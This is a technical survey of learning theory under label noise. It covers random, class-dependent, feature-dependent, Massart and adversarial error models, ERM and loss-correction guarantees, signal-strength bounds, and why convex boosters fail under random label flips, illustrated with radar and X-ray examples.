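# Robust learning under systematic label and feature errors: when the guarantees hold and when they fail

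## Random and systematic errors in training data

In supervised learning, a program learns to predict labels from labeled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", or patient records with a diagnosis. Some of those labels are usually wrong. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels in real datasets at roughly 5%, and lists the output of language models as a newer source of them. According to *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025), labeling mistakes in biological datasets are often confusions between closely similar categories. Researchers in robust learning study when a program can find the correct pattern despite such errors. Much of their work assumes that errors occur at random, which is not true of confusions between similar categories.

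For example, a coastal radar might record a hundred echoes, numbered from weakest to strongest. Echoes 1 to 50 come from buoys and echoes 51 to 100 from vessels. A program has to find a cut-off between the two. It classifies echoes up to and including the cut-off as buoys and the rest as vessels. With correct labels, it finds 50.

Suppose that a tired operator mislabels 20 of the hundred echoes, scattered evenly over the whole range. The error rate, meaning the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset, is 20%. The cut-off at 50 now conflicts with 20 labels. A cut-off at 70 conflicts with 32: 16 of the 20 echoes between 51 and 70, since only four of those carry the false label "buoy", and another 16 elsewhere. The cut-off with the fewest conflicts stays at 50 or within a few echoes of it. Now suppose that the error rate is still 20%, but the operator mistakes the 20 weakest vessels, echoes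 51 to 70, for buoys and gets everything else right. A cut-off at 70 fits every label, while the correct one conflicts with 20. The program therefore selects 70 and from then on misclassifies one echo in five.

The second pattern is realistic. *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (2026) mentions that annotators mistake some small vessels for buoys but rarely make this mistake with large ones. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues drew the same contrast using ten classes of points on a plane, flipping 20% of the labels in six different patterns. They concluded that where the errors occur matters as well as how many there are.

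Some patterns of error are harmless to some programs. If the operator had mislabelled the 20 strongest vessels as buoys, the cut-off at 50 would still have had the fewest disagreements with the labels, because no single cut-off can place buoys both below and above the vessels. A program with two cut-offs would have reproduced the errors.

### Classifiers, risk and empirical risk minimisation

An example consists of features x and a label. The features are whatever the program can measure, here the strength of the echo. The clean label y is the correct one, and the noisy label ỹ is the one the program receives, which may be wrong. A classifier h is a rule that assigns a label to any x.

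The risk of a classifier is the probability that it gets the clean label of a fresh example wrong:

R(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y).

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses "risk" only for clean labels and calls the same quantity for noisy labels, P(h(x) ≠ ỹ), the disagreement rate. A learner can compute neither, but it can count how often h disagrees with the m labels in its training set and divide by m. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a fixed set of classifiers, one for which this count is smallest. The radar program performs ERM over 101 cut-offs, from 0 to 100. When the operator mislabelled the weak vessels, ERM still worked as intended, but the count had become a poor guide to the risk.

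The error process is the rule that turns correct data into the data the learner sees. In *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) define it in general terms as a map from each clean observation to a probability distribution over corrupted ones. In their example, a learner wants to predict an expert's diagnoses but has only the records of the expert's apprentice. The learner still aims to predict as well as the expert, so success means low risk on clean data.

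### Error processes from random to adversarial

A **random error** has the same chance for every example:

P(ỹ ≠ y | x, y) = η.

With two classes, the flip rate η must be below 1/2, since at 1/2 the labels carry no information. With more classes, the usual model picks the false label uniformly at random from the other classes. Users who click the spam button by accident produce roughly this kind of error. *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014) lists such clicks among the everyday sources of label noise. Random flips are easy for ERM to handle because, in expectation, they don't change the ranking of classifiers.

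A **class-dependent error** has a chance that varies with the true class and with nothing else:

P(ỹ = j | y = i, x) = T(i, j).

The table T, called the transition matrix, has one row for each true class, and each row sums to 1. In Frénay and Verleysen's medical example, doctors confirm a disease by biopsy in patients but cannot justify a biopsy on healthy controls, who get a less accurate test and so carry more wrong labels. With two classes, theorists typically require only that the two flip rates add up to less than 1, so one of them may exceed 1/2. The average error rate of a dataset can conceal a flip rate that high. If a disease accounts for 2% of the records and nine in ten of those are mislabeled, they add only 1.8 percentage points to the average.

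With a **feature-dependent error** the chance also varies with x. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) uses one function of x for each true class, which gives

P(ỹ ≠ y | x, y) = ρ_y(x).

Oyen and colleagues cite blurred images and patients with contradictory biomarkers as causes of labeling errors. Frénay and Verleysen add speech recognition, where similar-sounding words get mixed up, and rare cases, where an expert has only a few precedents to rely on. They also point out that the overall error rate can be almost zero even when errors are concentrated in one region.

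**Massart noise** restricts this freedom with a cap:

P(ỹ ≠ y | x) = η(x) ≤ η_b < 1/2 for every x.

Some examples may be harder to label than others, but the correct label is still more likely than the wrong one at every point. A competent annotator who finds some cases difficult, but does better than chance on all of them, meets this condition. In the radar example, suppose the operator mislabels each of the 20 weakest vessels with probability 0.4. On average, the cut-off at 50 disagrees with the 8 wrong labels and the cut-off at 70 disagrees with the other 12, so the correct rule again fits the labels better. The original pattern, in which every weak vessel was labelled a buoy, violated the condition. Labels produced by an earlier model can violate it too. Diochnos notes that such a model may be wrong more than half the time in some parts of the data.

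An **adversarial error** is one that somebody chooses in order to do the most harm, subject to a budget. In the strongest common version, nasty noise, the adversary inspects the whole clean dataset and may then rewrite examples at will, as long as

the number of changed examples ≤ ηm.

Nasty classification noise is nasty noise in which the adversary may change only labels. In malicious noise, chance decides for each example whether the adversary may corrupt it. Diochnos calls the corruption noise when chance picks the examples and poisoning when the adversary does. Real cases of adversarial corruption include fraud on online platforms and, in Frénay and Verleysen's survey, deliberate mislabelling in the food industry. Adversarial models are also useful when errors are accidental, because a guarantee against every choice within the adversary's budget covers any accidental pattern of the same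 size.

### Two vocabularies and the word "systematic"

Many papers classify errors in training data as "completely at random", "at random" or "not at random", terms borrowed from the statistics of missing data. Papers do not always use these terms to mean the same thing.

| Error process | Frénay and Verleysen | Diochnos |
|---|---|---|
| Random | completely at random | completely at random |
| Class-dependent | at random | at random |
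| Feature-dependent, including Massart | not at random | at random |
| Adversarial | outside the scheme | not at random |

Frénay and Verleysen classify errors by whether the features influence the chance of an error. Diochnos classifies them by whether an adversary does, and he says that he departs from their usage and that no division is universally accepted. The older usage is still current. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), for instance, describes the slips of crowd workers as "completely at random" and the examples that people find hard as "not at random". A claim of robustness to errors "at random" may therefore include or exclude feature-dependent errors, depending on whose terms the writer follows. Neither scheme shows which process is common in practice, which Frénay and Kabán (2014) called an open question in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*.

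The word "systematic" is used even more loosely. Frénay and Verleysen quote an older description of noise as "nonsystematic errors", under which a systematic mistake would not be noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on models that learn to score text from graded human ratings, uses the word for a shift in the ratings. In its experiments, the shift did little harm because the model's learned thresholds between grades moved to compensate, whereas random label errors progressively lowered accuracy. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on human supervision of AI from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses "systematic error" more broadly, to include limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots, all of which can enter the judgements that developers use to train a model.

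For questions of robustness, it is most useful to define an error as systematic if its probability or direction depends on properties of the example or, when someone is judging a model's answers, on properties of the answer. Under this definition, a uniform shift of all ratings is not systematic, and class-dependent errors are the mildest kind of systematic error.

### What a robustness guarantee contains

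A proof that a learning method is robust specifies an error process and a class of data distributions. It then gives a bound on the learned model's error under those conditions, normally measured on clean data, and states how many examples and how much computing time the method needs.

A theorem that Dana Angluin and Philip Laird published in 1988 has this form. In Diochnos's version, the errors are random flips at a rate η no higher than a known bound η_b < 1/2. The data may follow any distribution, provided that the learner's finite set H of classifiers contains the correct rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, ERM then returns a classifier whose risk is below ε, as long as the number of examples satisfies

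m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²).

For the 101 radar cut-offs, with ε and δ both at 5%, this comes to about 18,500 examples if the bound η_b on the error rate is 20%, and about 166,000 if it is 40%. These numbers are sufficient, and a real problem may need far fewer, but the growth as η_b approaches one half is typical.

A learner can tolerate random label flips at any rate below one half, but it tolerates far fewer errors when an adversary chooses them. If an adversary can replace each example, label and features included, with some fixed probability, no learner can guarantee a risk below ε for every distribution once that probability reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target risk of 5%, this threshold is about 4.8%.

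The best achievable error also depends on the class of distributions and on whether the classifier may randomise its answers. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, works out this error for nasty noise at rate η. A deterministic classifier can achieve an error of 2η at best. A randomised one can achieve 1.5η if it must handle every distribution, and η if the learner knows the distribution of the features in advance. At a noise rate of 10%, those errors are 20%, 15% and 10%.

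The benefit of randomising is easiest to see when only labels change. If 40 of the hundred radar echoes are identical, an adversary can change 20 of their labels so that half are labelled "buoy" and half "vessel". The learner sees the same data whichever label is correct. A fixed answer is wrong on all 40 or on none, and the learner cannot know which, while a coin toss is wrong on 20 on average. Blanc regards the worst case for fixed answers as somewhat artificial, since it needs a single input that appears many times.

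Readers can easily miss whether an error is measured on the noisy labels or the clean ones. In the radar example, the cut-off at 70 disagrees with none of the noisy labels but has a risk of 20% on the clean ones. In 2019 Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first fast algorithm for learning linear classifiers under Massart noise on any distribution, with an error of at most η + ε. Diochnos cautions that this error is measured on the noisy labels, so the result does not meet the usual clean-data standard. Blanc makes a similar point about a model in which the adversary replaces the true labelling function with one that differs from it on a share η of the data. Plain ERM already achieves the best possible error against the replacement, about η, but a classifier with fixed answers can guarantee no better than 2η against the true function.

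Two guarantees with the same error bound can require different numbers of examples. Under malicious noise, the lowest possible error is half of η/(1 − η). Work from 1999 could approach that figure only with more examples than there are possible inputs. Blanc approaches it with a number proportional to d/ε², where d, the VC dimension, measures how rich the set of classifiers is and ε is the permitted excess error. For milder corruption, *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) shows that learning slows down only by a constant factor if the process is known and a linear map can undo it.

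An error bound does not guarantee that a method can run in a reasonable time. Blanc's algorithm is fast if a separate procedure can perform ERM quickly, which depends on the type of rule being learned. Finding the best radar cut-off only requires sorting the echoes, but for rules of the form "all of these features are present", ERM on noisy labels is computationally hard, as Diochnos explains.

### Errors in training and changes after deployment

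In machine learning, "robust" also commonly means resistant to attacks on the inputs of a finished system. Without touching the training data, an attacker might change a few pixels so that the system misreads an image. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples and the attacks evasion attacks. A classifier can be vulnerable to them even if it learned from perfect labels, and withstanding many wrong labels in training does not protect it. The error processes above instead affect the labels or features from which the system learns.

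A bound on the average error does not determine where the remaining mistakes fall, so training errors still have consequences when the system is used. AISI lists this among the problems that alignment methods have to solve. It asks how developers who have a bound on training errors can make sure that those errors have no correlations or structure that would work against human intentions in deployment.

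## Proofs about label errors when computing time is unlimited

A learner with unlimited computing time can compare every classifier in its set with every training label, so it can always carry out ERM, and only the data limits what it can learn. If two different sets of correct labels would produce the same noisy labels, no algorithm can tell which set is correct. Proofs in this setting therefore distinguish errors that raise the number of examples a learner needs from errors that no amount of data can overcome.

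Suppose annotators label each chest X-ray in an archive as showing pneumonia or not, and each scan has one correct label. On 90% of the scans, they choose the wrong label 10% of the time. The other 10% come from a new machine, and on those they are wrong 60% of the time, whichever label is correct. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 15%. In a second archive, the annotators get a random 40% of all labels wrong. Given enough scans, a learner can find the correct rule from the second archive but not from the first.

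### Random flips preserve the ranking of classifiers

If every label flips with the same probability r < 1/2, a classifier h can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. It can be wrong about a label that did not flip, which has probability (1 − r)R(h), or right about a label that did, which has probability r(1 − R(h)). The sum is

P(h(x) ≠ ỹ) = r + (1 − 2r) R(h).

When r is below 1/2, expected disagreement with the noisy labels increases with the risk R(h), so the classifier with the lowest risk also has the lowest expected disagreement. Diochnos points out that the argument holds even if no classifier in the set is perfect. If r exceeds 1/2, the ranking of classifiers reverses.

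Random flips multiply the gap between two rules' rates of disagreement with the labels by 1 − 2r. In the archive with 40% random errors, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of the scans disagrees with 42%, so a gap of ten percentage points on clean labels shrinks to two. Diochnos's proof requires a sample large enough to estimate each classifier's disagreement to within half of this smaller gap. Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so a gap five times smaller requires 25 times as many examples. This is why the factor (1 − 2η_b)² appears in Angluin and Laird's theorem.

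The argument is exact only for a learner that counts mistakes. Most programs minimise a smoother loss, which also depends on how confident each prediction is. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, worked out what random flips do to such a loss. Flipping a label with probability r has the same effect as replacing it by a coin toss with probability 2r. The expected loss on noisy labels is therefore

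(1 − 2r) × [clean loss + (2r / (1 − 2r)) × loss on coin-toss labels].

If the loss counts mistakes, every classifier has an expected error rate of 1/2 on labels set by coin tosses, so the second term is constant and the ranking of classifiers does not change. For the logistic loss of a linear model, the second term grows with the size of the model's weights and favours less confident predictions. Statisticians often add such a penalty on purpose, and Lee and Barber found that a few flipped labels can improve a model trained on a small sample. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) shows that a loss tolerates uniform flips if its values for the two labels add up to the same constant for every prediction.

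Some standard methods fail under random label flips even with unlimited data. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, proved this for linear discriminant analysis, which estimates the average and frequency of each class and draws a straight boundary between them. In their simulation, 90% of examples belonged to one class, and 30% of labels flipped. About four in five of the examples with the rare label therefore came from the common class, which distorted the estimates. The method's error stayed above the best possible error of 7.0% however large the sample. The method almost always fails in this way unless the two classes are equally common. Nearest neighbours and support vector machines did converge to the best possible error.

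### Correcting the loss for class-dependent errors

If the two classes have different flip rates, the ranking can change. Write p(x) for the probability that an example with features x is truly positive, ρ₊ for the flip rate of positives and ρ₋ for that of negatives. The probability that the noisy label is positive is then

p̃(x) = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) p(x) + ρ₋.

The best classifier for clean labels predicts "positive" when p(x) is above 1/2, and the best one for noisy labels does so when p̃(x) is above 1/2, so their predictions can differ. If the labels come from a test that misses 40% of the cases of a disease and never gives a false positive, p̃(x) exceeds 1/2 only when p(x) exceeds 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. A learner that fits these labels would classify a patient with a 70% chance of disease as healthy.

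In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to repair this by changing the loss. Let ℓ(t, y) be the loss of prediction t when the label is y, with y equal to +1 or −1. The corrected loss is

ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − ρ₋ᵧ) ℓ(t, y) − ρᵧ ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

where ρᵧ is the flip rate of the class y and ρ₋ᵧ that of the other class. The learner applies ℓ̃ to the noisy labels and otherwise proceeds as usual.

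The corrected loss is unbiased, meaning that for any prediction its average over the random flips equals the original loss on the clean label. Take an example that is truly positive. Its noisy label is positive with probability 1 − ρ₊ and negative with probability ρ₊, so the average is

(1 − ρ₊) ℓ̃(t, +1) + ρ₊ ℓ̃(t, −1).

After substitution, the two ℓ(t, −1) terms have coefficients −(1 − ρ₊)ρ₊ and ρ₊(1 − ρ₊), so they cancel. The coefficient of ℓ(t, +1) is (1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ₋) − ρ₊ρ₋, which equals 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ and cancels the denominator. The same steps work for a true negative.

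With the disease test, for instance, ρ₊ = 0.4 and ρ₋ = 0. Suppose the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and the classifier labels a sick patient healthy. The corrected loss is 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 if the patient is recorded as sick and 0 if the patient is recorded as healthy. Sick patients are recorded as sick 60% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 1, the correct loss for a mistake.

The cancellation requires the true flip rates. Natarajan and colleagues assumed in their proofs that the learner knows both rates, but in experiments they tuned them by cross-validation. Estimating the rates from noisy data alone takes further assumptions. Even with the right rates, dividing by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ magnifies random fluctuations. The sampling-error term in their bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), so the learner needs more examples as the sum of the flip rates approaches 1. Given enough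 examples and a rich enough set of classifiers, the risk still approaches the lowest possible value.

### Flip rates that vary with the features

When the flip rate r(x) differs between examples, each mistake of a classifier changes its disagreement with the noisy labels by a different amount. If each example has one correct label, then

The probability that h disagrees with the recorded label, P(h(x) ≠ ỹ), equals the label error rate plus the average, over all examples, of a term that is 1 − 2r(x) where h is wrong about the true label and 0 where it is right. Here r(x) is the probability that the recorded label of x is wrong.

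Wherever r(x) is above 1/2, the contribution is negative, so a mistake there reduces the classifier's expected disagreement with the noisy labels. In the first X-ray archive, the correct rule disagrees with 15% of the labels. A rule that is right on the ordinary scans and wrong on every scan from the new machine disagrees with 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 13%. ERM with enough data will choose the second rule if its set of classifiers includes it, and will then be wrong on a tenth of the scans. More data of the same kind makes this choice more certain.

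Loss correction does not help if the learner knows only the average error rate. Inverting the equation for p̃(x) gives the corrected probability (p̃(x) − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). When a scan from the new machine does show pneumonia, the noisy label is "pneumonia" 40% of the time. With both flip rates set to the average of 15%, the corrected probability is (0.4 − 0.15) / 0.7 ≈ 0.357, which is still below one half and further from the true value of 1 than the uncorrected 0.4. With both rates set to the machine's own 60%, the formula gives (0.4 − 0.6) / (1 − 1.2) = 1, which is correct.

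The learner cannot infer this 60% from the noisy labels. Suppose there were a third archive in which the correct labels of the new machine's scans were all reversed and the annotators were wrong on them 40% of the time. Its noisy labels would have the same distribution as the first archive's, so any learner that classifies the new machine's scans correctly in one archive gets them wrong in the other. A learner that tossed a coin for each of these scans would be wrong on 5% of all scans on average in either archive.

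Theorists had earlier proved positive results by ruling such cases out. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* covers Massart noise whose flip rate does not depend on the class. Under these conditions the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. The theorem bounds a classifier's excess risk, which is its risk minus that of the best possible classifier:

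clean excess risk ≤ noisy excess risk / (1 − 2ρ_max),

where ρ_max is the highest flip rate at any point. The bound covers every classifier, so any method that comes to predict the noisy labels as well as possible also comes to predict the clean ones as well as possible.

This guarantee assumes that the learner can choose among all classifiers, and it may fail for a restricted set. Suppose a learner has only two rules. Rule A is wrong on 10% of cases, all in a region without label errors. Rule B is wrong on 20% of cases, all in a region where 40% of labels flip. A's mistakes add 10 percentage points to its disagreement with the noisy labels, while B's add only 20 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 4. ERM therefore picks B, which has twice A's risk, although no flip rate exceeds 40%.

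The guarantee also depends on the goal being to minimise mistakes. A doctor might instead want to flag every patient whose chance of disease is above 20%. A patient at exactly that threshold has a noisy label of "disease" with probability 26% if the flip rate is 10%, and 44% if it is 40%. Only a threshold of one half stays the same at every flip rate, so when flip rates vary between patients, the doctor can't use a single threshold on the noisy probabilities and would need to know each patient's flip rate.

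The bound above becomes useless as ρ_max approaches one half, even if only a handful of examples have such a high flip rate. Tsybakov's noise condition instead allows flip rates arbitrarily close to one half, but limits how common such examples are through an exponent α between 0 and 1. The best achievable learning rate remained open for decades because the known upper and lower bounds differed by a logarithmic factor. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) closes the gap with a new algorithm. For a fixed level of confidence, the excess risk falls as (d/n)^(1/(2 − α)), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples. To halve the excess risk, a learner needs about four times as many examples when α is near 0 and about twice as many when it is near 1.

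Cannings and colleagues allowed the flip rate to depend on the class as well as the features. In their main theorem the two rates must add up to less than 1 by a fixed margin at every point, and the difference between them must be small where the true label is uncertain. They state the second condition as

(ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)) / [(2p(x) − 1)(1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x))] ≤ a* < 1.

If 30% of positive labels and no negative labels flip, a patient with a 90% chance of disease gets a positive noisy label with probability 63%, so the best prediction is still positive. For a patient with a 60% chance, the probability is 42%, so the best prediction under the noisy labels is negative, which is wrong. When both conditions hold, the clean excess risk is again at most a constant times the noisy excess risk. The conditions amount to assuming that the best classifiers for noisy and clean labels agree on every example,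 but with real annotators the two classifiers will usually disagree on some.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, dropped that assumption and required only that the two flip rates at each point sum to at most ρ < 1. They proved that ERM on noisy labels has an excess risk of at most 3ρ over the best classifier in its set, apart from sampling error. They also proved that every learner has an excess risk of at least ρ/16 on some problem, whatever the sample size.

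The lower bound comes from a pair of problems that a learner cannot tell apart. With ρ = 0.4, one group of examples is positive with probability 62.5% in the first problem and 37.5% in the second. In the first problem 20% of the group's positives flip, and in the second 20% of its negatives do, so half of the group's noisy labels are positive in both. Flip rates well below one half can therefore make learning impossible when the true labels are uncertain and the errors affect one class more than the other. The paper describes its two bounds as matching, but the constants differ by a factor of 48, and the upper bound can be very loose. For random flips at 10%, ρ is 0.2 and the upper bound is 60%, while the ranking argument shows that the lasting excess risk is zero.

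### Relative signal strength

A single cap on the flip rates says little about where the noisy labels are still useful. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, introduced a measure that applies to each point separately and to any number of classes K. Let pⱼ(x) be the probability that the clean label at x is class j, and p̃ⱼ(x) the same for the noisy label. The relative signal strength at x is

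M(x) = minⱼ [maxᵢ p̃ᵢ(x) − p̃ⱼ(x)] / [maxᵢ pᵢ(x) − pⱼ(x)],

with 0/0 counted as infinity. The numerator is the lead of the most common noisy label over class j, and the denominator is the lead of the most likely clean label over the same class. Taking the minimum over j picks out the class for which the comparison is least favourable.

Suppose that the second of three classes is certainly correct and the noisy labels are split 30%, 60% and 10%. The noisy lead over the first class is 0.3 and the clean lead is 1, so the strength is 0.3. If the most common noisy label were a wrong class, the noisy lead over that class would be zero, and so would the strength. Apart from ties, a strength of zero means that the best classifiers for the noisy and clean labels disagree at that point.

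With two classes the definition reduces to

M(x) = max{ (p̃(x) − 1/2) / (p(x) − 1/2), 0 }.

Random flips at rate r give a strength of 1 − 2r everywhere, which is the factor from the ranking argument. In the X-ray example:

| | Noisy label is right | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|
| First archive, ordinary scans (90%) | 90% of the time | 0.8 |
| First archive, new machine (10%) | 40% of the time | 0 |
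| Second archive, all scans | 60% of the time | 0.2 |

Where the strength is above κ, every unit of clean excess risk produces more than κ units of noisy excess risk. A classifier that predicts the noisy labels nearly as well as possible must therefore be nearly optimal there on the clean labels too. Elsewhere it could be wrong every time. Zhu and colleagues combine the two cases into an inequality that holds for every classifier and every κ > 0:

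clean excess risk ≤ P(M(x) ≤ κ) + (noisy excess risk) / κ.

If a classifier in the first archive has a noisy excess risk of 0.8 percentage points, its clean excess risk is therefore at most about 10% + 0.8%/0.8 = 11%.

Their main theorems concern all problems in which the strength exceeds κ on at least a share 1 − ε of cases. For any learner that sees only n noisy examples, some problem in this class has an expected excess risk of at least

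((K − 1)/K) ε + a term of order 1/(κ√n).

Zhu and colleagues derive the first term by assigning probability ε to a single point whose noisy label is always class 1, whatever its true class. If the true class is equally likely to be any of the K classes, any guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The second term is the usual sampling error, made larger because a weak signal takes more examples to detect.

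The upper bound is for ERM applied to the noisy labels as if they were clean, a strategy that also did well in the authors' tests on human-labelled images. Its expected excess risk is at most

ε + a term of order (1/κ)√(V/n), up to logarithmic factors,

where V, the Natarajan dimension, is the multi-class counterpart of the VC dimension. The theorem requires independent examples and a set of classifiers that contains the best one for the noisy labels. In the first X-ray archive, that is the rule that gets every scan from the new machine wrong.

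For two classes and ε = 10%, the permanent parts of the two bounds are 5% and 10%. ERM on the first archive ends up at 10%. The bounds differ by a factor of two because the proof of the lower bound allows the learner to be told which region has no signal, so it can guess at random there. ERM is not given this information and follows the misleading labels.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the noise is nearly optimal in the worst case over a large class of problems. Loss correction can still help when the flip rates are known. For the patient with a 70% chance of disease and a test that misses 40% of cases, the noisy label is positive with probability 42%, so the relative signal strength is zero and a learner that ignores the noise wrongly predicts no disease. A learner that knows the flip rates recovers the true probability, 0.42/0.6 = 70%, and predicts disease. The lower bound does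 not apply to this learner because the noisy data do not contain the flip rates.

The bounds penalize a weak signal as much as no signal, although more data can overcome a weak one. A third theorem distinguishes the two, under the assumption that the share of cases with strength at most κ is no more than ε + Cκ^α, for some constants C and α > 0. The excess risk of ERM is then at most ε plus a term that shrinks as n^(−α/(2 + 2α)), up to logarithmic factors. Now ε can equal the share of cases on which the best classifiers for noisy and clean data disagree. But learning is slower. With α = 1, the second term falls as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) when every case outside the region of no signal has a strength above some fixed κ.

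Zhu and colleagues also showed that, if each example has one certain correct label, the region of no signal disappears exactly when the correct class is the most common noisy label at every point. With ten classes, a learner can then tolerate error rates of almost 90%, provided that the errors are spread over the nine wrong classes so that the correct class remains the most common label. If annotators confuse a class mainly with one similar class, much lower error rates can make the learner fail. For example, if labels are correct 40% of the time and name the similar class 45% of the time, the learner reaches the wrong answer.

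The requirement is stricter when the clean labels are uncertain. Label errors leave the best classifier unchanged for every possible clean distribution only if, at each point, they are equally likely for every true class and spread evenly over the wrong classes. The overall error rate may vary from point to point. In simulations with evenly spread errors, accuracy stayed close to the best achievable until the error rate reached about 50% with two classes and 90% with ten, and then dropped sharply.

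### Adding a small clean sample

A learner can overcome these limits if someone checks some of the labels. In April 2026, Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, analysed a large noisy dataset of n examples with a much smaller sample of n₀ examples for which the learner has both the noisy and the clean label. Their method estimates the flip rates from the small sample and the noisy probability p̃(x) from the large one. It then relabels an example as positive if p̃(x) is clearly above

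1/2 − (ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x))/2

and as negative if p̃(x) is clearly below. For the examples in between, it either asks an expert or draws a label at random according to the estimated probability.

How many clean labels the method needs depends heavily on the type of error. For class-dependent errors, the learner has to estimate only two numbers from the small clean sample. The squared error of these estimates falls as 1/n₀, where n₀ is the number of clean labels, so doubling the sample halves it. For feature-dependent errors, the learner has to estimate two whole functions. With neural networks, the bound on the squared error falls only as n₀ to the power −2s/((2s + k)(D + 1)), up to logarithmic factors. Here D is the number of features, s measures how smooth the functions are, and k ≤ D measures their complexity. With D = 10, s = 2 and k = 2, the exponent is about −0.06, and halving the bound takes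 more than 90,000 times as many clean labels. This is an upper bound, so the method may do much better in practice, but the proof guarantees little for a small sample.

If experts label all the uncertain examples, the bound on the final classifier's excess risk has the same order as with n fully clean examples, and the share of examples that need an expert tends to zero. Without experts, the bound has an extra term that depends on how well the learner estimates the flip rates. For feature-dependent errors, this term shrinks as slowly as the exponent above suggests.

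These results also assume that the two flip rates add up to less than 1 at every point. In the first X-ray archive they add up to 1.2 on the new machine's scans, and the method would fail there even with exact flip rates. A scan that shows pneumonia has a noisy probability of 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the method labels it healthy. If the annotators missed 60% of the pneumonia cases on that machine but raised false alarms on only 10% of the healthy scans, the rates would add up to 0.7. The threshold would then be 0.25, and the method would label the scan correctly.

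## Proofs about efficient algorithms as errors become less random

A computer can compare 101 radar cut-offs in an instant, but 100 yes-or-no features give 2^100 rules of the form "all of these features are present", far too many to check one by one. Theorists call a learning algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features d and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted excess error. Some guarantees can be met by a learner with unlimited time but apparently not by any efficient algorithm.

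Most research on this gap concerns linear classifiers, also called halfspaces. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and predicts "positive" when the sum, w·x, is above zero. If some linear classifier fits the clean labels perfectly, linear programming finds one efficiently. Efficient algorithms have also existed since the 1990s for labels that each flip at random with the same probability. But most programs used in practice minimise a convex loss instead, and even random flips can be a serious problem for them.

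### Random flips and convex losses

Boosting builds an accurate classifier by taking a weighted vote of many weak rules, each only slightly better than chance. Popular versions such as AdaBoost and LogitBoost choose the weights w to minimise the average of φ(z), where z = y(w·x) is the margin of an example with label y = ±1 and x lists the rules' predictions. The margin is positive when the vote is right, and its size reflects how confident the vote is. The function φ is convex and falls towards zero as the margin grows, as with AdaBoost's φ(z) = e^(−z).

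Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that for every such φ and every flip rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a small dataset that a linear classifier fits perfectly when the labels are clean. When labels are flipped at that rate, the weights that minimise φ on the noisy data misclassify half of the clean data. Stopping training early or limiting the size of the weights does not prevent this.

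The construction needs only three points, all with the true label "positive". The number γ is small and depends on φ and the flip rate.

| Example | Features | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | (1, 0) | 1/4 |
| Puller | (γ, 5γ) | 1/4 |
| Penalizers | (γ, −γ) | 1/2 |

The weights (1, 0) classify every point correctly. On clean data, raising the first weight lowers the loss on every point, so nothing goes wrong. On noisy data, some copies of the large-margin example are labeled negative, and a large first weight gives each of them a very large loss. The first weight therefore stays moderate, which leaves the pullers and penalizers with scores near zero. The learner can improve those scores only through the second weight. Raising it helps a puller five times as much as it hurts a penalizer, and there are only twice as many penalizers as pullers, so the second weight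 rises until the penalizers are misclassified.

With the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)), a flip rate of 10% and γ = 0.01, the weights that minimize the loss are about (2.3, 18.8). The large-margin example scores 2.3, the puller 0.96 and the penalizers −0.16. In Lee and Barber's decomposition of the loss, random flips act as a penalty on confident predictions. This explains the result, because the penalty here falls mainly on the only weight the correct classifier needs.

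The damage is smaller in a version with 21 features, where a majority vote of the features is always right. In a quarter of the examples (the large-margin examples), all 21 features match the label. In another quarter (the pullers), only the first 11 match, and in the remaining half (the penalizers), a random mix of 11 matches. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) trained several boosters on 800 such examples with 10% of labels flipped and tested them on clean labels. LogitBoost was wrong on 26.6% and Real AdaBoost on 28.2%, while two boosters designed for robustness, RobustBoost and ARB-2, were wrong on 11.0% and 9.8%. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) found that after 100 rounds of LogitBoost on similar data, mislabelled large-margin examples and pullers had large weights in the training objective, while each penalizer had little weight.

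The 2010 theorem compares minimisers directly and needs no assumption about which problems are computationally hard. It does not show that random label flips make linear classifiers hard to learn, since other efficient algorithms can learn them despite the flips. Researchers have mostly blamed the failure on the convex loss or the boosting procedure, but Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, blame the restriction to linear classifiers.

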